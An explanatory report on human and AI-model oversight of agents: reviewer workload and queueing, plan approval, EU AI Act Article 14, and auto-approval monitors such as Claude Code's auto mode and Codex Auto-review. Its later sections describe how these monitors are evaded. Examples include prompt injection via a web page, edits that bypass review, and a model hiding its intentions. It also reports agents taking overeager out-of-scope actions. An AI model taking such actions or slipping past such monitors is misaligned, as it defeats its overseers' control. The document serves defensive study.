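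For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, followed by an undo button. This would remove many prompts and keep people's attention for actions that can't be undone. It seems sensible, but like the two kinds of refusal, it is a design proposal, and none of these studies tested whether it reduces harm.

### Asking about plans

One question about a plan can replace dozens about single steps, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people consider the plan before answering. The purchasing company could ask a manager each morning to approve a list of suppliers, quantities and a total budget for the day's orders.

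Plan approval can become a habit as well. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) reports interviews with ten software practitioners, six of whom described skimming plans, limiting their reading time or waving plans through. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Another said repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter". Felder and colleagues then built a tool that lets developers edit a plan, question its assumptions and add tests that the result must pass. Sixteen developers tried it alongside the ordinary plan displays of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They felt more in control with the new tool but took longer.

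An agent may also depart from the plan. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 runs by programming agents, which found that the agents often did this. Yet some of the 17 experienced developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* treated the plan as a stand-in for the agent's actual work, so that they had less to check. Even when the plan is sound, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves it at a high level cannot catch a wrong argument in a later call. For example, a reviewer could approve the plan "Pay the paper supplier", and the agent could later fill in a thief's account number.

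Experiments on planning are not very encouraging about people's judgement either. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) let users edit an agent's plan before it ran. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, it found that this did not lead users to trust the agent appropriately. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a comparison of several ways to oversee agents that use a computer. The method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them.

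The company can avoid some of this by turning the approved plan into rules. If the manager approves five suppliers and a total of $12,000, software can enforce both limits for the rest of the day and send any call that breaks either one back to the manager. The manager then decides what the agents should buy, which people seem willing to think about, and the software does the repetitive work of checking each call against the plan.

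### What Article 14 asks

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize the Act, overseers should be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, intervene, and override, reverse or disregard that output. They should also stay alert to automation bias, which makes oversight unreliable.

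None of this requires a person to approve every action. A company could meet much of it with good monitoring, a working stop button and staff with the authority to use it. An approval button would not be enough if the person pressing it cannot interpret what the agent is about to do. Mitchell and colleagues complain that rules of this kind barely address whether overseers can realistically meet them at each decision.

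The duty does not apply yet. High-risk obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments are now in force, and Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists Article 14 among the obligations that the original proposal would delay. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law (Annex I), it is August 2028, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. An agent that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but one that orders office paper probably would not.

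### A person on every consequential action

The argument for having a person approve every consequential action starts from the limits of testing. An agent is useful because nobody has to specify its steps in advance, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that this also makes it impossible to list all its possible failures beforehand. Some of those failures are irreversible, so someone has to judge the action while the agent is running. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) likewise says that high-impact actions generally need a preview, a confirmation or explicit approval, though it doesn't require the same procedure for deletions and bank transfers.

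On this view, Anthropic's 13.6% reflects a bad design. The testers had to do a job while supervising an agent through a stream of nearly identical prompts. Mitchell and colleagues would add deliberate pauses at important moments, train people to recognise their own fatigue, rotate reviewers and give them enough hands-on work to keep their skills. Hossain and colleagues' results lend this view some support, since a better display cut harmful approvals by more than half. But the advice about skills is hard to follow. For example, an accountant may no longer recognise a normal invoice after agents have handled every routine one for two years.

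Critics call such approval a formality. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* took Anthropic's earlier figure of 93% as an admission that many approvals are not meaningful reviews. A more serious criticism is that an empty approval can be worse than none. In Yan's experiment, the group with standing rules felt as much in control as the others but let about 60% of the overreach through. The programmers who missed defects were usually confident in their code. A company where a person approves every payment may see no urgent need to restrict its agents' credentials, and when something goes wrong, whoever clicked "approve" gets the blame.

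The critics are right about prompts that interrupt people in the middle of their own work, and much of the most damaging evidence against human approval comes from such prompts. But nobody has measured how well a specialist does with a few well-presented decisions a day, so the critics go beyond the evidence when they dismiss all human approval, and their opponents have no evidence for this case either. Until someone measures it, the purchasing company would be wise to assume that its accountant will miss a fair number of bad payments, and to keep a hard limit at the bank on how much any single approval can release.

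## How many decisions reviewers can handle

A reviewer's workload is the number of decisions multiplied by the minutes each one takes. Suppose a decision at the purchasing company takes five minutes, including the time to open the invoice and look up the supplier. Reviewing all 50,000 of the fleet's daily actions would take about 4,170 hours, or at least 521 people working eight hours without a break. Reviewing only the 400 irreversible actions would take about 33 hours, or at least five people. Reviewing only the 60 actions that the rules leave undecided would take one person five hours.

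Reviewing fewer actions saves far more time than reviewing each one faster. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers with the best display took about 33 seconds per request and approved about a quarter of the harmful ones. At that speed, reviewing every action would still take 58 people.

Hurrying also makes reviews worse. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of items, *L* is the time each one needs at the required depth, and *C* is the time reviewers have. When *V* × *L* is larger than *C*, reviewers must skip some items or give each one less attention. Naito writes about patents, courts and peer review, and some evidence comes from patent offices. When a promotion leaves examiners with fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. The harm from hurrying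 may be moderate in some fields. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that radiologists who double their reading rate raise their risk of overlooking something by 25%.

Reviewers may also have to fix the errors they miss. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) therefore count the expected repair time as part of each review. If the accountant misses one error a day and needs three hours to fix it, her five hours of reviews become eight hours of work, which fills her day.

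### Why requests wait

The accountant has five hours of reviews in an eight-hour day, but some requests still have to wait because they don't arrive at even intervals. If three arrive within a minute, the third waits while she deals with the other two.

The standard model of such a line is the M/M/c queue, which grew out of work on telephone exchanges. Each M stands for "memoryless". A new request is equally likely in the next minute however long ago the last one came, and a review is equally likely to finish in the next minute however long it has already taken. The *c* is the number of reviewers, who share one line. Besanson applies this model to escalations and gives the average wait before a review starts as

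*W* = *P* / (*cμ* − *λ*)

where *λ* is the number of requests per hour, *μ* is the number each reviewer can finish per hour, and *P* is the probability that a new request finds every reviewer busy. The denominator is the team's spare capacity.

For the purchasing company, *λ* is 60 / 8 = 7.5 and *μ* is 12. With one reviewer, *P* is the share of time she is busy, 7.5 / 12 = 0.625. The average wait is 0.625 / (12 − 7.5) = 0.139 hours, or 8.3 minutes. With two reviewers, *P* is 2*ρ*² / (1 + *ρ*), where *ρ*, the share of time each one is busy, is 0.3125. *P* therefore falls to 0.149, and the average wait falls to about half a minute.

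The same model gives the share of requests that wait longer than a time *t*, which is *P* multiplied by *e*<sup>−(*cμ* − *λ*)*t*</sup>.

| Cases a day | Reviewers | Time busy | Average wait | Wait over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 63% | 8.3 min | 30% |
| 60 | 2 | 31% | 0.5 min | 1% |
| 110 | 1 | Overloaded | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |
| 110 | 2 | 57% | 2.4 min | 8% |
| 400 | 5 | 83% | 3.7 min | 12% |

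The rows with 110 cases add 50 false alarms a day, the number a detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate would raise on the whole fleet. One reviewer then has more than nine hours of work in an eight-hour day. About 14 cases would be left at the end of each day, and if they carried over, about 70 would be waiting by Friday evening. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would raise 500 false alarms a day. Handling these and the original 60 cases would take at least six reviewers, more than it takes to review every irreversible action.

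Waits grow faster and faster as reviewers approach full capacity. If one reviewer handled the original 60 cases but took six minutes per decision instead of five, the average wait for a case would more than double, to 18 minutes.

The agents' output also affects the review queue. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), a simulation of mixed teams of people and agents, assumes that escalations arrive at random, at a rate proportional to the work the agents complete. If that is right, people would get twice as many requests, on average, when the agents do twice as much work.

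### Bursts, lunch breaks and other complications

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently, that review times vary a lot, and that no request leaves the queue before someone decides it. It also gives a long-run average, so a queue that starts each morning empty will do somewhat better, especially if the reviewers are nearly at capacity.

If the accountant takes an hour for lunch, seven or eight requests pile up, and she returns to nearly 40 minutes of work.

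Bartolucci and Vivo use a formula for a single queue that separates the effect of irregularity from the effect of workload. The average wait is *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*), times a variability factor, times the average review time. For the accountant, this is 0.625 / 0.375 × 1 × 5 minutes, or 8.3 minutes, as before. If every review took exactly five minutes, the variability factor would be 0.5 and the average wait would fall to about four minutes.

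Bursts raise that factor. A standard approximation by the mathematician John Kingman sets it to half the sum of two measures of irregularity, one for the gaps between arrivals and one for the review times. Each measure is the variance divided by the square of the mean, and equals 1 in the M/M/c model. With the same 60 cases a day, if the measure were 4 for the gaps and still 1 for the review times, the factor would be 2.5 and the accountant's average wait would be about 21 minutes.

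Agents may well produce bursts of review requests, since many can react to the same price change or start work on the same schedule. Suppose 20 requests arrive together and each takes five minutes to review. The last request waits 95 minutes with one reviewer and 45 with two, even though two reviewers would hardly ever keep anyone waiting on an average day. If all 20 requests come from the same event, it may be better to show them to the reviewer as one decision.

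### When the wait is too long

Whether eight minutes matters depends on the reversibility window. If the software holds a payment until someone approves it, an invoice due on Friday can wait all afternoon. An agent trying to shut a hacker out of a server can't wait that long. The window is also strict when an action goes ahead unless someone stops it. If the company delays outgoing emails by ten minutes so that a single reviewer can cancel them, about 30% will be sent before she opens them.

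The company could add a second reviewer. The two should share a queue, which would keep the average wait to half a minute. If each had a separate queue of 30 cases, the average wait would be 2.3 minutes, because one reviewer could be idle while cases piled up for the other. However, two reviewers would spend less than a third of their time on reviews, so the company would probably give them other work, and people tend to review badly when approval requests interrupt another task.

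The company could instead escalate fewer cases. Besanson suggests giving the agent a summary of the rules so that it makes fewer requests that need a person, and argues that halving the requests can help an overloaded team more than hiring would. Whether it does depends on the size of the team. With 400 cases and five reviewers, halving the cases cuts the average wait from 3.7 minutes to 7 seconds, while adding a sixth reviewer cuts it to 54 seconds. But with 110 cases and one reviewer, adding a second reviewer cuts the wait to 2.4 minutes, while halving the cases cuts it only to 6.7 minutes.

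Besanson also recommends "tightening" the escalation condition when waits are too long, but elsewhere in the paper tightening it sends reviewers more cases and makes waits longer. Here Besanson apparently means escalating earlier in a task, which gives reviewers more time but doesn't reduce their work.

Some actions are better blocked outright. If few emails need to discuss contract terms, the company can forbid agents to send such emails and have its staff write them.

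Other actions can happen later. The agents could prepare payments during the day and the accountant could review all ten at four o'clock, when she has nothing else to do. This removes the interruptions and most of the urgency, though it doesn't reduce the workload either.

### A ten-minute deadline

In Besanson's example, an agent asks to place a purchase order for €50,000 or more. The software holds the order and sends it to a group of procurement managers, who have 600 seconds to approve, change or refuse it. If nobody decides in time, the software refuses the order. Besanson uses this default because a system that approved orders when nobody was available would have no human oversight just when it was busiest.

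If a manager refuses a request, the agent can look for another way to do its task, but if the manager doesn't respond in time, the agent's run ends. A slow reviewer could therefore disrupt legitimate work more than a strict one.

The ten-minute timer runs until the manager decides, so it covers both the wait and the review. If the fleet's 60 daily cases had the same deadline, about 47% would miss it with one reviewer and 16% with two. More staff would barely improve on 16%, because in the M/M/c model about 14% of reviews take longer than ten minutes even when they start immediately. Real review times may vary less than in the model, which would lower these shares. The true shares would also be somewhat lower because each timeout would shorten the queue for the remaining cases.

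The company sets the ten-minute deadline in Besanson's example, and few large purchase orders are that urgent. With an hour to decide, one reviewer would miss the deadline in only about 1% of cases. A company that uses default deny should count its timeouts, because staff will soon want to turn the control off if half of all legitimate orders fail because nobody answered.

### Choosing cases when reviewers are busy

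A system can consider how many cases are already waiting for review when it decides what to send to a person, rather than following a fixed rule. Computer scientists call this kind of problem "learning to defer", which means training software to decide which cases to handle itself and which to pass to an expert. Much of that work assumes that the expert is always available and that passing on a case carries a fixed penalty.

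*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies how to choose which social media posts to send to human reviewers when reviewers are extremely scarce. In 2023 Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts for each reviewer. The paper's method sends a post to a person only if the expected loss from letting software alone decide is larger than the delay another review would cause, which it estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. In simulations, this worked better than methods that ignored the queue, including some that adjusted to changes in arrivals and staffing.

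They also found a weakness in the common practice of reviewing the posts that software scores as borderline. Some kinds of post are consistently borderline, so a reviewer learns little by looking at one. Other kinds are harmless on average but occasionally terrible, and those deserve more of a reviewer's time. The fleet's free-text emails probably belong to the second group.

Wang and Rachev (2026) argue in *Operating Imperfect AI* that software should decide more cases itself as the backlog grows. In their model, each new case delays everyone behind it, so the longer the queue, the riskier a case has to be to justify human review. This is nearly the opposite of default deny. If the purchasing fleet followed this rule without limits, a payment that would need approval at ten in the morning could go out unreviewed at noon.

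Wang and Rachev consider an organisation that sets a maximum risk for automatic decisions. Cases above that limit must go to a person, however long the queue is. If those cases arrive faster than reviewers can finish them, no review threshold can both stay within that limit and stop the backlog from growing, so the organisation has to add staff or take on less work.

The company can therefore combine the two approaches. When reviewers are busy, it could let more edits to draft orders through, because anyone can undo them, while still refusing Fedwire payments that nobody has approved. Someone could also flood the queue deliberately, which is another reason not to relax the rules for irreversible actions when the queue is long.

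Wang and Rachev add that software should escalate more decisions when it becomes less reliable, for example because its environment has changed. A company that keeps its reviewers fully busy in normal weeks will have nobody free when that happens. Wang and Rachev assume in their model that reviewers never make mistakes, however long the queue, and they name fatigue as the next factor to add.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) account for reviewer fatigue in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their system counts the cases a reviewer has had that day and learns when to stop sending more. They assume that reviewers improve slightly as they warm up, get worse as they tire, and recover overnight. In tests on image classification, the system was more accurate than earlier methods that sent people the same share of cases. The tired experts were simulated, so the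 tests show that the method can adapt to a fatigue curve, but not what a real reviewer's curve looks like.

Zhang and colleagues' system lets the AI decide even hard cases when the simulated expert is exhausted. That makes sense for image labelling, where every image needs some label, but a payment can often wait until the next morning, when the reviewer is rested.

### Can escalating everything be less safe?

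If reviewers get worse as they tire, a system that sends them every action might let through more harm than one that sends them fewer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by coding agents, such as installing a package or deploying to a test system. Turan chose mostly hard cases and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block.

Many of the actions had no clearly correct rating. Turan had a language model rate them in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict compliance officer. Agreement among the three was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Human raters might agree more or less than this.

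In the simulation, software gives each action a risk score, lets the low-scoring ones run, and escalates the rest to a human reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until she reaches her capacity. After that, each further review lowers her chance of catching one by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, her chance falls to 20% at the 65th review.

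| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The safest policy in each case escalated well under 100% of the actions. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and the result depends on that assumption. The curve may also overstate how well reviewers do at the start. It assumes that a fresh reviewer misses nothing, but most of the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command even early in the session.

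The simulation also lets the software only run an action or ask a reviewer about it. With a capacity of 25, the best policy still let through 42% of the dangerous actions, which no company would accept for bank transfers. If the software could also refuse actions or hold them until the next day, it could avoid overloading the reviewer without running the actions the reviewer has no capacity to check. Turan's result is a good reason to stop asking people about harmless actions, but it is a weak reason to let dangerous actions run because the reviewer is tired.

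### Setting a capacity budget

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends that organisations set limits in advance on how many cases of each risk level a reviewer handles in a given period. When the load exceeds these limits, the system should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers.

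They don't suggest any numbers, and a company will probably have to find its own. Naito proposes plotting reviewers' daily workload against their errors, such as wrong approvals and decisions later reversed, and setting the limit safely below the point where errors begin to rise. For example, *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites research that found significantly more errors when radiologists read over 20 CT scans of the torso in a day. The accountant has too few errors on record for a reliable plot, so she would have to start with a cautious guess.

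The budget also has to allow for waiting. Suppose the company wants 95% of requests to reach a reviewer within ten minutes. The M/M/c queueing formula gives a limit of 22 cases a day for one reviewer, which is less than two hours of work, and 98 for two reviewers who share a queue. A very small team therefore needs a lot of idle time, unless the actions it reviews can safely wait longer.

The choice of agent also affects how much work people must review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To meet the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 1,000 tasks a day and five minutes per review, the first system would need an extra person reviewing for a full workday.

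### Signs of overload

A review team can be overloaded even when it has no queue, which makes the problem harder to notice. Bartolucci and Vivo show that, in their model, it is rational for reviewers under pressure to check fewer cases and spend less time on each. The queue then shrinks because the reviews have become worse. Reid and colleagues also warn that oversight can fail this way long before any visible accident.

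They recommend tracking several measures, including how long reviewers spend on each decision and how often they overrule the agent. If the accountant's average falls from five minutes to 40 seconds while her cases stay about as difficult, she has probably stopped opening the invoices. A falling override rate is harder to interpret, because she may have stopped reading or the agents may have improved.

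Planted errors can help to tell these explanations apart. The company adds a request it knows is wrong, such as a payment with an altered account number, and records whether the reviewer catches it. The software must block the payment even if she approves it. Reid and colleagues also suggest having someone judge old cases with plenty of time, and comparing those answers with what reviewers catch under a normal load. The difference is a fairly direct measure of how much reviewers miss because of their workload.

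A small team needs a long time to get a useful estimate of its detection rate. If the company plants one error each working day and the accountant catches 14 of 20 in a month, her true detection rate could plausibly be between about 50% and 85%. The planted errors add less than 2% to her workload, and they may make her more careful because bad requests would no longer be so rare.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a design that responds automatically to a flood of escalations, either by narrowing what the agent may do or by requiring a second approver. Narrowing the agent's permissions seems better, because a second approver doubles the work on each case when reviewers are already overloaded. The design also records who gave each approval, so that someone can later find out who was approving by reflex. But if reviewers did so because their workload was impossible, the record may mostly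 help the company blame them.

### When to change the workflow

Hiring another reviewer makes sense if requests wait too long, reviewers still catch the planted errors, and the number of requests is fairly steady. The company should change the workflow instead if reviewers miss planted errors even when the queue is short, or if escalations are growing faster than it can hire and train people. This means writing better rules, fixing a noisy detector, delaying actions that can wait, or taking some actions away from the agents.

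If the number of cases keeps growing, extra staff only postpone an overload. Naito calculates that if the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the review capacity delays the overload by 2.6 years. If the purchasing fleet's 60 daily cases grew at that rate, reviewing them would fill the accountant's whole day in less than two years, and the waits would become unacceptable well before then. If the cases doubled every year, doubling the staff would delay the overload by only one year.

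Before hiring anyone, the company should count the cases that would still need human review after all sensible changes to its rules and detectors. If its reviewers couldn't give that many cases proper attention, the agents are attempting more high-stakes actions than the company can supervise, and it has to let them attempt fewer.

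## Using a second model to approve actions

A company can also reduce its reviewers' workload by letting a second language model handle most approvals and leaving a few to people. Makers of coding agents have gone furthest with this, because their users would otherwise face dozens of permission prompts a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced such a reviewer in March. OpenAI released Auto-review for its Codex agent a month later, and the coding tool Cursor has a similar feature.

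Auto mode was optional at first, but by November 2026 Anthropic had made it the default on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Sessions that run without a person start in manual mode, which refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has allowed it in advance. A downloaded project can't turn off the checks through its own settings file. If the file is set to do so, the session starts in manual mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

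### Auto mode step by step

When an agent in Claude Code proposes an action, the software first applies the user's rules. A "deny" rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule prompts the user, and an "allow" rule usually lets the action run. Auto mode suspends very broad "allow" rules, such as one that permits any Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the reviewer.

The software then allows most read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder. Anthropic reasons that reviewing every edit would slow ordinary coding and that users can inspect them later through version control.

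Most other actions, mainly shell commands and network requests, go to the model reviewer. It first gives a one-word answer and is told to block if in doubt. An allowed action runs, while a flagged one goes back to the same model, which rereads the material and reasons about it before deciding. Most actions pass the first check, so the slower second one runs only occasionally.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way instead of working around the decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode goes back to prompting the user as usual. In a session without a user, the first version of auto mode ended the run when it reached this limit. The current version refuses the action and lets the agent continue. Anthropic described the limit as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing for something the user wouldn't want, so unattended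 runs now have less of this protection.

The reviewer also checks any task that one agent hands to another. Without this check, the first agent's instructions would look as if they came from the user.

### Hiding the agent's reasoning

The reviewer reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, because they could mislead it. For example, an agent trying to delete a branch might write that the user had already agreed or that the branch was its own. The software also removes tool results from the reviewer's input, because a file or web page could contain a prompt injection aimed at the reviewer.

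Removing the tool results makes some decisions harder. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found it in a list or invented it. The reviewer did worse on overeager actions when Anthropic included both the agent's text and the tool results. It missed the fewest of these actions when it saw only the tool calls, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

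Anthropic has since begun giving the reviewer facts that its own software collects. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the software checks whether there is any. Before a code push, it checks whether the destination is public. These checks give the reviewer some of the missing context without relying on the agent's account.

### What the second check costs

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the first check alone and for the two together.

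| Test set | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If an agent makes 10,000 calls a week and 10 of them are harmful, the second check lets through about one more harmful call and avoids about 810 false alarms.

That looks like a good trade-off for most coding, but a company might prefer to use only the first check for bank transfers. If the same error rates applied to the purchasing fleet's 40 daily Fedwire payments, the first check would flag three or four legitimate payments a day, few enough for the accountant to review easily. Anthropic measured those rates on coding agents, so they may not apply to payments.

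The 17% may also be too low. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The sample therefore excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, and a model may also be more likely to miss those.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user says "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the agent tries to force-push, which can overwrite the shared history of a branch. The user asked for a clean-up but never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer took this as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

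The current documentation sets stricter conditions for consent. To clear a block, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. The approval normally covers one action. A user can restrict the agent more easily, by writing "don't push" in the conversation. But the reviewer finds that restriction by rereading the conversation for each decision, so it can be lost when the software condenses a long session, whereas a "deny" rule stays in force.

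### OpenAI's funnel and Cursor's small model

Auto-review depends more on a sandbox, where Codex works freely. A separate agent reviews requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the result with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI.

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
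| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, the user would have received 720 prompts instead of three. But the sandbox had already made review unnecessary for 93% of the actions, and a sandbox with different limits would change all the numbers. The funnel also doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful.

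The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests in a sample that users had approved themselves. This is a weak test because users approve nearly everything, and a reviewer that never refused would score 100%. The safety tests on synthetic cases are more useful. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. When the test also included injections that tried to delete or tamper with data, it denied 90.2% of injections. Trębacz and colleagues say that the additional misses were mostly cases too minor to block.

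Auto-review's reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer reads the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not its hidden reasoning, and can look things up without changing anything. It may therefore be able to find out who owns "job abc123", but hostile text in a tool result can also reach it. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, stop the agent's current turn. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer also checks the retry and may deny it again.

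Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. Their testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. They also say it does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look routine or do damage inside the sandbox, where nobody reviews its actions.

Cursor's reviewer, the default for new users, is a small model that can open files in the project. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that this matters because a command such as "python script.py" may be safe or dangerous depending on what the script contains. They tested the reviewer on 6,122 labelled examples from about 12 hours of their colleagues' work, and on invented cases of rarer dangers. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Gomes and McPeak don't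 report what share of dangerous actions the reviewer misses, so these figures show only that it rarely interrupts users.

### Dangerous commands and planted instructions

In an Anthropic experiment, most of the 1,053 paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that auto mode had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 89.6%, so these testers would have added almost nothing as a second check.

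The commands were obviously dangerous, so the 89% figure is a poor guide to subtler cases. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the same sessions. Without that number, readers can't tell how well auto mode distinguishes dangerous commands from harmless ones, since a reviewer that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053.

Apollo Research tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the attacks to strengthen the reviewer, and Apollo then tested the new version on others that Anthropic had never received. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the unseen set is better evidence, because the combined figure includes attacks Anthropic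 used to improve the reviewer. Anthropic doesn't say whether false positives rose, so the new version could be catching more attacks because it is stricter, not because its judgement is better.

Anthropic also commissioned prompt injection tests from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But even with the permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so the result mainly reflects the models' own resistance rather than auto mode's checks.

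The Codex results are better evidence of what a reviewer can add. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Some of that reduction may come from the sandbox, which full access removes. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83% may already be out of date.

A fixed set of attacks can't show what a determined attacker would achieve. Willison reports that Anthropic's Cat Wu said, before these tests came out, that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes how the security researcher Johann Rehberger later attacked Opus 5 in auto mode. Starting from a request to summarise a web page, he got the agent to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts. Anthropic replied that the system was working as designed.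 If so, a company whose agents read web pages still needs a sandbox to limit what an attack can reach.

### When the user doesn't state the limits

Independent researchers found much higher miss rates when users' requests were vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling old jobs or deleting old files. In each one, the agent could easily affect something outside the task, such as a colleague's job with a similar name. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 out-of-scope actions, or 81%.

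Almost half of the missed actions never reached the reviewer. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the project file that listed them, and auto mode allows such edits without review. Version control offers little protection if editing the file changes a live system. The reviewer also did badly on the actions it received, missing 70% of the out-of-scope ones and blocking 32% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues used deliberately ambiguous tasks, so they don't regard their 81% as contradicting Anthropic's 17%.

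A test from November 2026 suggests that much of the problem is missing information. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on a third agent, Qwen Code. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke only limits that were stated in neither the request nor any tool result. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files, and the benchmark counted a colleague's files as off limits although the user hadn't said so. A careful person who saw only the same request might also have approved the deletion.

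The researchers then added a statement of the missing limits to each request. One statement allowed the agent to delete files only if they were in the development environment and belonged to both a user called Alex and one part of the software. The reviewers judged the same actions again, with and without these statements.

| Reviewer | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False positives, original request | False positives, limits stated |
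|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stronger reviewer models didn't reliably help. When Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed actions for Claude Code, it refused every one of the second-stage requests. Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no answer, so its misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but the number of legitimate actions it blocked rose from 23 to 134 in a separate set of 224.

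Yang and colleagues also tested nine models under a common procedure. With the original requests, adding information such as tool results and the owner of each target cut false positives from 25% to 16% but didn't reduce misses overall. The added information did reduce misses when the requests stated the limits. In that case, the models missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations without tool results, because a job number alone doesn't show who owns the job, but only 4% with them. Hiding tool results from the reviewer, as Anthropic does, can therefore increase misses. The test included no hostile text, so it couldn't measure the benefit of hiding them.

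Stating the limits also changed what the agents did. In 384 new runs, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action. This may be the most useful result for a company, since the reviewer has less to catch when the agent has been told its limits. However, Yang and colleagues took the limits from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, while limits that real users write will often be incomplete and incorrect.

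### Can one uncertain model check another?

Besanson objects that model reviewers are themselves unpredictable. In computer security, a reference monitor is a component that checks every access, that nobody can tamper with, and that is small enough to analyse for errors. A language model can meet the first two requirements if software sends it every action and protects it from the agent, but nobody can analyse it the way an engineer can analyse a short rule.

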